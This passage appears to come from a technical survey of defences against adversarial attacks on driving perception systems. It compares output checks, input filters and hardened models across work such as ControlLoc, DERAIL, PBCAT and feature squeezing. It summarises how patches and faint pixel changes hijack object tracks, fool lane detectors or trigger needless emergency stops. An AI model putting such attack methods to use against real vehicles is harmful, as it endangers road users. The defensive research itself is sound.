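Chen and colleagues also object that Tramèr's measure counts every rejection of an altered image as a success. A detector called CCAT had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection on handwritten digits, and rejected only 1.82% of genuine images. Yet an attacker could make it reject 99.30% of test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, which is barely visible. When Chen and colleagues counted rejections of images altered by up to a tenth of the attack budget as errors, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.3% to 100%, while CPR's stayed at 43.3%. Not counting these rejections as errors makes detection look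 easier than it is for uses such as driving, where the car needs an answer.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combined rejection with transduction, which means training on the unlabelled test images before classifying them. They report these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% |
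| Rejection and transduction | 73.9% |

They point out that 73.9% is below the 79% ceiling suggested by Tramèr's theorem, though that ceiling is based on the best result at the time and is not a proven limit. The benefit of rejection alone is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of attacks, Palumbo and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model with rejection kept only 45.8% accuracy. A car could not use the combined method as described, because it would have to retrain the model on new frames before acting on them.

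### Why the proof does not cover patches

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for the usual norms but not for patches. Suppose the attacker puts a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the top left corner of an image. The classifier then searches for an image that the detector accepts by changing another square of the same size, and finds one by changing the bottom right corner. That image differs from the genuine one in two separate squares, so a detector that is robust to a single patch may accept it with the wrong label. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

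The same argument proves a weaker version, in which a detector robust to any two patches yields a classifier robust to one, because the image that the search finds is always within the detector's guarantee. The masking proofs have a similar structure, using single masks for certified detection and pairs of masks for certified recovery.

### What remains of the case for lane verification

Xu, Ju and Wagner argued that classifying one reported lane as real or fake is easier than finding all the lanes in a scene. Tramèr's proof concerns class labels, but it applies to any system whose output is correct, wrong or a refusal. This includes a lane detector with a verifier, if the car treats a rejected lane as a refusal. If the detector and verifier together were robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, a slow program could find lanes with the same robustness to changes of up to 4/255 by searching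 for a nearby image whose lanes the verifier accepts.

Verification could still need far less computation. The slow program would have to run the verifier an astronomical number of times, while the car runs it once per lane. But the theorem does limit how much robustness to faint changes a verifier can add. A small network trained on ordinary highway images could make the system highly robust at 8/255 only if the same data also allowed highly robust lane finding at 4/255.

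Tramèr's plausibility test gives a rough check on the published results. Under the adaptive bounded attack, the verifier had a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.8%. Ignoring the lane detector's own errors, these rates imply that a slow lane finder could be right about 86% of the time under perturbations of up to 4/255. Researchers have no long record of robust lane detectors to compare this with, so the figure is not clearly implausible. But a joint attack on the detector and the verifier could lower it.

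Attackers on real roads are more likely to use a patch. The verifier did better against patches, but its developers tested only one patch at a time. Even the weaker version of the theorem requires robustness to two patches at once, so those results imply nothing about how hard it is to find lanes when there is a patch on the road.

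## Output checks compared with input-side defences and hardened models

Tramèr's theorem limits how much robustness a check can add, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should install a check, filter the images or retrain the model. That choice depends on whether the defence gives a correct output or only an alarm, how much it reduces accuracy on genuine images, how well it withstands adaptive attacks, how much computation it needs, and whether it requires retraining the perception model.

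### One transformation used as a filter and as a check

Feature squeezing allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same alteration can serve as an input-side defence or as an output check. The classifier can label only the squeezed image, as an input-side defence, or label both the original and the squeezed image so that the two predictions can be compared.

Xu and colleagues tested bit-depth filters, which reduce the number of bits used for each colour, on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the classifier mislabelled every image from the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A four-bit filter restored the correct label for 84% of these images and lowered accuracy on genuine images from 94.84% to 93.11%. Across all eleven attacks, however, accuracy with the filter was only 44.82%. They concluded that bit-depth filters were not good enough to use alone, even against attackers who do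 not account for them.

The table compares four squeezers as filters and as checks. The filter columns give the share of attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the check columns give the share of successful attacks that the check flagged. Each check's threshold was set with a target false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Squeezer | Filter, Carlini–Wagner L2 | Check, Carlini–Wagner L2 | Filter, all attacks | Check, all attacks | Filter, genuine images |
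|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit colour | 40% | 80.9% | 20.55% | 30.9% | 94.55% |
| 4-bit colour | 84% | 93.6% | 44.82% | 44.6% | 93.11% |
| Non-local smoothing | 84% | 93.6% | 53.00% | 55.1% | 91.18% |
| Median smoothing | 87% | 97.9% | 77.27% | 83.6% | 89.29% |

The advantage of a check over a filter is clearest with five-bit colour. A check can catch an attack even if the prediction doesn't return to the correct class, because the prediction only has to move far enough to pass the threshold. Rounding to five bits often lowered the model's confidence in the wrong label without correcting it, so the check caught twice as many of these attacks as the filter repaired.

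For four-bit colour, the overall figures are almost equal, and the filter seems better suited to a system that needs an answer. On 10,000 genuine images, it would cause about 173 extra wrong labels, while a check at its 5% limit would raise 500 false alarms. However, the filter gives no warning when it causes a wrong label. The check leaves every original label in place, so the system can choose what to do with the images it flags.

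A defender could try to get both benefits by using the filtered label only when the check raises an alarm. This would help with many attacked images, but the genuine images that cause false alarms are the ones whose predictions change most after squeezing. For those images, the filtered label is often wrong.

Using the squeezer as a check also makes some adaptive attacks harder. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who faces a one-bit filter and sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but the filter turns the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. A check would compare the prediction for that picture with the prediction for the grey original, so the attacker would have to control both. Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing have controlled both predictions, but they needed larger changes to the image.

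### Input filters against attacks on driving systems

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five filters against a patch that misleads both an object detector and the tracker that follows it. Brief detector errors have little effect on their own because a tracker usually starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and keeps the track for a while if the object disappears. *ControlLoc* cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a meaningful effect.

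ControlLoc exploits the tracker's tolerance. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector drop the car's box and report a similar one slightly to the side, which the tracker treats as the same car moving sideways. After an average of 2.8 frames, the track has drifted too far for the tracker to match it to the car's real position, and the error can persist after the attack stops. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests, with a patch covering an average of 12% of the target car.

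Ma and colleagues tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, Gaussian noise, median blur and non-local smoothing as filters. Median blur partly reduced the attack's success, particularly with a wide window, but some attacks still worked and the blur also lowered the detector's mAP on genuine images. They judged these filters impractical for driving. Some attacks may have still worked partly because they optimised the patch to work under random shifts, rotations and colour changes. A pattern that survives those changes is likely to survive a mild filter too.

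*Off the Rails* reports similar tests on planners that compute a trajectory directly from camera images. These planners choose the highest-scoring trajectory from a fixed list. The DERAIL attack changes the front camera's pixels by up to 8/255 to make the planner choose an unsafe trajectory. The researchers then filtered the images from all three cameras with colour jitter (random colour changes), smoothing or Gaussian noise.

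The attack's success rate stayed at 100% with every filter, but this is a less informative measure than the collision rate because it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. By that standard, a patch of random texture succeeded in 44.78% of tests on one planner, DiffusionDrive, while lowering its average score by only 0.5%.

| Planner | No attack | DERAIL, no filter | Colour jitter | Smoothing | Noise |
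|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.87% | 44.29% | 36.69% | 27.15% | 34.46% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.72% | 54.05% | 53.51% | 54.70% | 53.31% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.78% | 44.64% | 41.46% | 42.42% | 42.94% |
| GTRS-Dense | 11.12% | 37.27% | 37.64% | 38.77% | 41.16% |

Smoothing prevented about 40% of the collisions that the attack added for DiffusionDrive, but it barely changed the results for the three GTRS planners. Noise made GTRS-Dense collide more often. The attacker had not adapted to these filters. Gradients pass easily through smoothing, so an attacker who included it in the optimisation could probably cause some of the collisions that smoothing had prevented.

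*Securing the Lane* (2025) tested patch attacks on four lane-detection networks in a driving simulator and found a different ranking of defences. Gaussian noise and adversarial training considerably reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy, while Gaussian blur did worse than expected. Smoothing was the best filter for DiffusionDrive, and noise was not among the filters that helped against ControlLoc. A filter's success against one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will protect another model or task.

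### Hardened detectors and patch-based adversarial training

A hardened model gives an output for every image and has no separate filter or check for an attacker to bypass. Most research on adversarial training concerns faint changes to every pixel, which do not resemble printed patches or clothing. Li and colleagues did train a detector on patches, but doubling the patch size in training made it much less robust, perhaps because an unrestricted large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

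Their method, PBCAT, combines strong changes in small areas with a faint change to the whole image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g}\; L\big(f_\theta(x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \lVert \delta_g \rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

δ_p is the patch pattern, δ_g is the faint change, and the mask M selects the pixels where the patch applies. For each labelled object, the software places a square at a random position inside the object's box. It divides the square into a grid and keeps the half of the cells where the loss has the largest gradients, since changes there should harm detection most. The random position matters because a patch at a fixed place in the box would reveal where the box is, and the detector could learn to rely on it.

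PBCAT computes the gradients for the attack and for the model's weights in the same backward pass, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training. This removes a common objection to adversarial training, which otherwise at least doubles the computation. The developer still has to retrain each detector, and a company that buys a sealed perception system may be unable to retrain it.

PBCAT's results are the best evidence for hardening models against physical attacks. A Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT kept an AP of 60.2 against the patterned clothing of AdvTexture and 56.4 against the camouflage clothing of AdvCaT. The undefended detector and four patch-locating defences all scored below 5 against the same clothing. Against AdvTexture, PBCAT scored 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defence. The attacks were adaptive, and PBCAT had not trained on clothing, so the result does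 not depend on recognising a familiar pattern. At an AP of about 60, the detector still makes many errors.

Hardening can also be combined with a filter. Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training with the one-bit filter on handwritten digits, using PGD attacks. When the perturbation reached 0.4, beyond the limit of 0.3 used in training, the hardened classifier alone classified 14.84% of images correctly, an ordinary classifier with the filter 87.60%, and the hardened classifier with the filter 94.21%. These results show that the methods can complement each other, but not how well the combination would protect a car, because the attack didn't account for the filter and one-bit colour suits black-and-white digits unusually well.

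### Why 99.9% and 19% do not measure the same thing

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compared their multi-task check with RobustDet, a 2022 method for hardening detectors. Their check matches a detector's boxes against a segmentation model's masks. RobustDet replaces each convolution filter with a weighted mixture of several filters, and a small extra network sets the weights for each image. Chen and colleagues reported a "detection rate" of 99.9% for their check and 19% for RobustDet.

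The check's rate is the share of attacked images it flagged. RobustDet raises no alarms, so its rate is the share of attacked images on which the detector's output matched the correct labels closely enough to pass a threshold. The table breaks down what the system would receive for 1,000 attacked images. The entries for correct outputs and missed attacks follow from the published rates and the ordinary detector's mAP of 0.18 under attack.

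| Defence | Correct output | Alarm | Wrong output, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task check on an ordinary detector | Almost none | 999 | About 1 |
| RobustDet | 190 | None | 810 |

The check is far better when the danger is acting on a wrong output. But it leaves a system that must know where the pedestrians are with almost no usable output, while RobustDet gives a usable answer about a fifth of the time.

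The test was also harder for RobustDet. Chen and colleagues ran PGD against the hardened detector, so the attacker targeted the whole defence. The images used to test the check came from an attack on the ordinary detector alone, which was not designed to keep boxes and masks consistent. Under an adaptive attack on a different pair of models, the check's AUC fell to 0.95. The 99.9% figure is also reported without a false-alarm rate, which a fair comparison would need.

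RobustDet's score may partly reflect weak training. Chen and colleagues adapted the method to Faster R-CNN themselves, and acknowledge that better settings could improve its results. The hardened detector reached 19.8 mAP on genuine images, down from 30.2, so it would probably have failed on some of the 810 images even without an attack. On attacked images, it scored 6.2 mAP, well above the ordinary detector's 0.18 but still poor.

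The check's two models did take up less space than RobustDet (350 MB compared with 643 MB) and run faster (20 frames a second compared with 11).

The defender also has to choose between a sensitive alarm and a useful backup output. The two models that produced the 99.9% result have the same type of backbone, so the attack on the detector also disabled the segmentation model. Mask2Former, which has a different backbone, kept 9.4 of its 21.0 mAP under the same attack. The check was less sensitive when Mask2Former was paired with this detector, but the car would have more information to use after an alarm.

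### The price of alarms

The lane verifier of Xu, Ju and Wagner classifies every reported lane in every frame. In the test with the adaptive bounded attack, it wrongly flagged 4.3% of real lanes, and the system ran at 27 frames a second. On a road where the detector reports four lanes, the average number of false flags is:

$$4 \times 27 \times 0.043 \approx 4.6 \text{ per second}$$

This average is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how the errors are spread across frames. If they are independent, the chance that a frame contains at least one false flag is 1 − 0.957⁴, or about 16%. The system would then wrongly flag something in four or five frames every second.

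A stricter threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% would still produce about one false flag a second, and the verifier would miss about half of the fake lanes from the same attack. Filters and hardened models cause no false alarms, but they also make mistakes on genuine images, and those mistakes reach the planner without a warning. A fair comparison weighs the harm from 4.6 false flags a second against the harm from the extra errors of a less accurate model.

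### Voting over several frames

The usual remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames before acting. If each frame has probability p of a flag and the errors are independent, the probability of at least k flags in n frames is:

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The table applies this formula to four lanes, using the verifier's false-alarm rate of 4.3% and its detection rate of 90.2% under the same attack. The last column gives the chance that the rule flags a fake lane in one frame or one set of five frames.

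| Rule | False alarms, all four lanes | Fake lane flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag counts | 4.6 a second | 90.2% |
| At least 3 of the last 5 frames | One every 12 seconds | 99.2% |
| All of the last 5 frames | One every 17 hours | 59.7% |

Five frames take 0.19 seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels less than four metres in that time. On these figures, voting looks like an excellent solution.

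The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. If worn paint or glare makes a lane look fake, it will often look fake in the next frame too, because the scene has hardly changed. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate stays at 4.3%, but a lane wrongly flagged in one frame has a 90% chance of being wrongly flagged again in the next. A new run of five or more false flags would then begin about every three seconds, instead of less than once in 17 hours. The 90% is invented for illustration, and Xu, Ju and Wagner did not measure how errors carry over between frames.

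Missed attacks probably persist in the same way. A patch that fools the verifier in one frame may also fool it in the next four, so the 99.2% is also too optimistic. Evidence from another camera, a map or a frame from several seconds earlier would be less likely to contain the same error than five nearly identical images. SentiNet's vote over ten frames was correct on both of its test videos, but two videos are too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur on a longer drive.

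### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Xu, Ju and Wagner leave open which response to an alarm is safest. The best choice depends on how often the check is wrong, since a car can briefly ignore a suspicious lane several times a second but cannot brake that often.

The mildest response is to discard the flagged lane and continue with the remaining lanes or a recent path. Jiao and colleagues' planner does something similar, using outputs stored from the last 0.35 seconds. This works for a brief disturbance, but not for a long patch on the road.

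The system could also run a slower defence only on flagged frames. If a repair method needs ten times the detector's computation and the check flags 5% of frames, the repair adds an average of half the detector's computation per frame. The car still has to wait for the result on each flagged frame, so methods that take several seconds remain unsuitable.

Handing control to the driver takes longer. With the 2.5-second reaction time that Sato and colleagues used, a car at 45 mph travels about 50 metres before the driver responds. A vehicle with no driver needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down or stopping in a safe place. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it detects an attack. That works if the drone can navigate home without the model under attack, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway has no equally simple option.

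### Attackers who want an alarm

An attacker who wants the vehicle to stop only needs to trigger an alarm. This is easier than an adaptive attack, which has to fool the perception model and stay below the check's threshold. Random noise was enough to trigger the edge comparison of Klingner and colleagues, and barely visible changes made the CCAT detector reject almost all of its test images.

Attackers can realistically aim to make a vehicle stop, even if it has no output check. One version of the ControlLoc attack makes a parked car appear to move into the road, so that the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. In simulation, this version succeeded in 91.3% of runs, while the version that hides a real obstacle to cause a collision succeeded in 71.3%. A check that responds to every alarm with emergency braking could therefore detect an attack and still cause the stop the attacker wanted.

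The response to a detected attack should do less harm than the attack itself. Discarding a detected lane for a few frames gains an attacker little, whereas a full stop on a motorway may be exactly what the attacker wanted. Certified recovery, filters and hardened models avoid this problem because they still produce an output, but only for the attacks they withstand.

### From wrong outputs to wrong movements

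The value of any of these defences depends on whether the error it prevents would have changed the vehicle's path. A closed-loop test feeds the vehicle's movement back into what its sensors receive next, so errors can grow or fade over time. Sato and colleagues' dirty-road attack succeeded in a simulated closed-loop test.

The evidence from ControlLoc is partly closed-loop. Ma and colleagues printed their patch, put it on a real car and filmed it inside a parking garage and on the garage's roof. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of the videos. They then fed the resulting tracker errors into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator at 20 and 40 km/h. Across eight conditions with 20 runs each, 81.3% of runs ended in a collision or a needless emergency stop, while no runs did without an attack. This is strong evidence that a hijacked track can change the car's behaviour. But the simulator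 received recorded errors, not images of the patch, so the experiment did not test whether the patch keeps working as the car brakes or turns.

*Off the Rails* gives an example of errors that do not carry through to the vehicle's path. One of its comparison attacks distorts the planner's internal image features as much as possible within the 8/255 limit. This raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate only from 0.99% to 1.02%, whereas DERAIL, which targets the trajectory, raised it to 38.42% under the same limit. A check that monitored only the internal features might raise an alarm for the nearly harmless attack, so its detection rate would not measure how many collisions it could prevent.

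Patches did less damage than faint changes to the whole camera image. The researchers optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and used it throughout that drive. On average across the drives, these patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.30% to 13.56%, and GTRS-Dense's from 0.69% to 2.90%. These figures come from a benchmark that simulates the car following one planned trajectory while other road users do not react. A real car would plan again from new images a moment later, which could correct the error or make it worse.

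The researchers suggest checking the chosen trajectory with fixed geometric rules, for example by rejecting any path that leaves the road or crosses another vehicle. This output-side check would ignore perception errors that don't affect the plan. But it would need reliable positions for the road and the other vehicles, which an attack on the cameras could also corrupt.

A check could also compare the plans of two different planners. In *Off the Rails*, perturbations made for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, so an attack on one would often leave the other's plan intact. But two planners can reasonably choose different paths around the same obstacle, and the check would have to tolerate those differences. The researchers tested neither idea.

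There is little closed-loop evidence for output-side checks. Xu, Ju and Wagner tested their verifier on separate highway images, and Chen and colleagues scored their check image by image. Jiao and colleagues simulated a whole lane-keeping system, and their changes kept the car much closer to its course under the dirty-road attack. That result reflects a changed planner as much as a check, which suggests that the response to a suspicious output should be tested as much as the detection.

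### The comparison on five counts

Hardened models have the strongest evidence of resisting adaptive attacks, but output checks are easier to add to an existing system and reduce accuracy less. The table's figures come from different tests, so the table compares the kinds of benefits and drawbacks, and the exact scores are not comparable.

| | Output-side check | Input-side filter | Hardened model |
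|---|---|---|---|
| What the system receives | Usually an alarm, or an output with suspicious items removed | An output for every image, with no warning if it is wrong | An output for every image, with no warning if it is wrong |
| Accuracy on genuine images | Unchanged for accepted images, but often about 5% false alarms | Falls from 94.84% to 93.11% with four-bit colour on CIFAR-10, and further with stronger filters | Falls from 30.2 to 19.8 mAP with RobustDet |
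| Adaptive attacks | Broke most checks that independent researchers tested | Largely defeated JPEG compression, smoothing and LGS | PBCAT kept about 60 AP against adversarial clothing |
| Running cost | About 3 milliseconds for lane verification, or a second full model for a multi-task check | Very little for simple filters, but up to 32 seconds for patch removal with PAD | None added by adversarial training, but RobustDet nearly doubled the memory of the two-model check |
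| Retraining the perception model | Not needed, though some checks train a separate network | Not needed, though some filters train a separate network | Needed for every new model |
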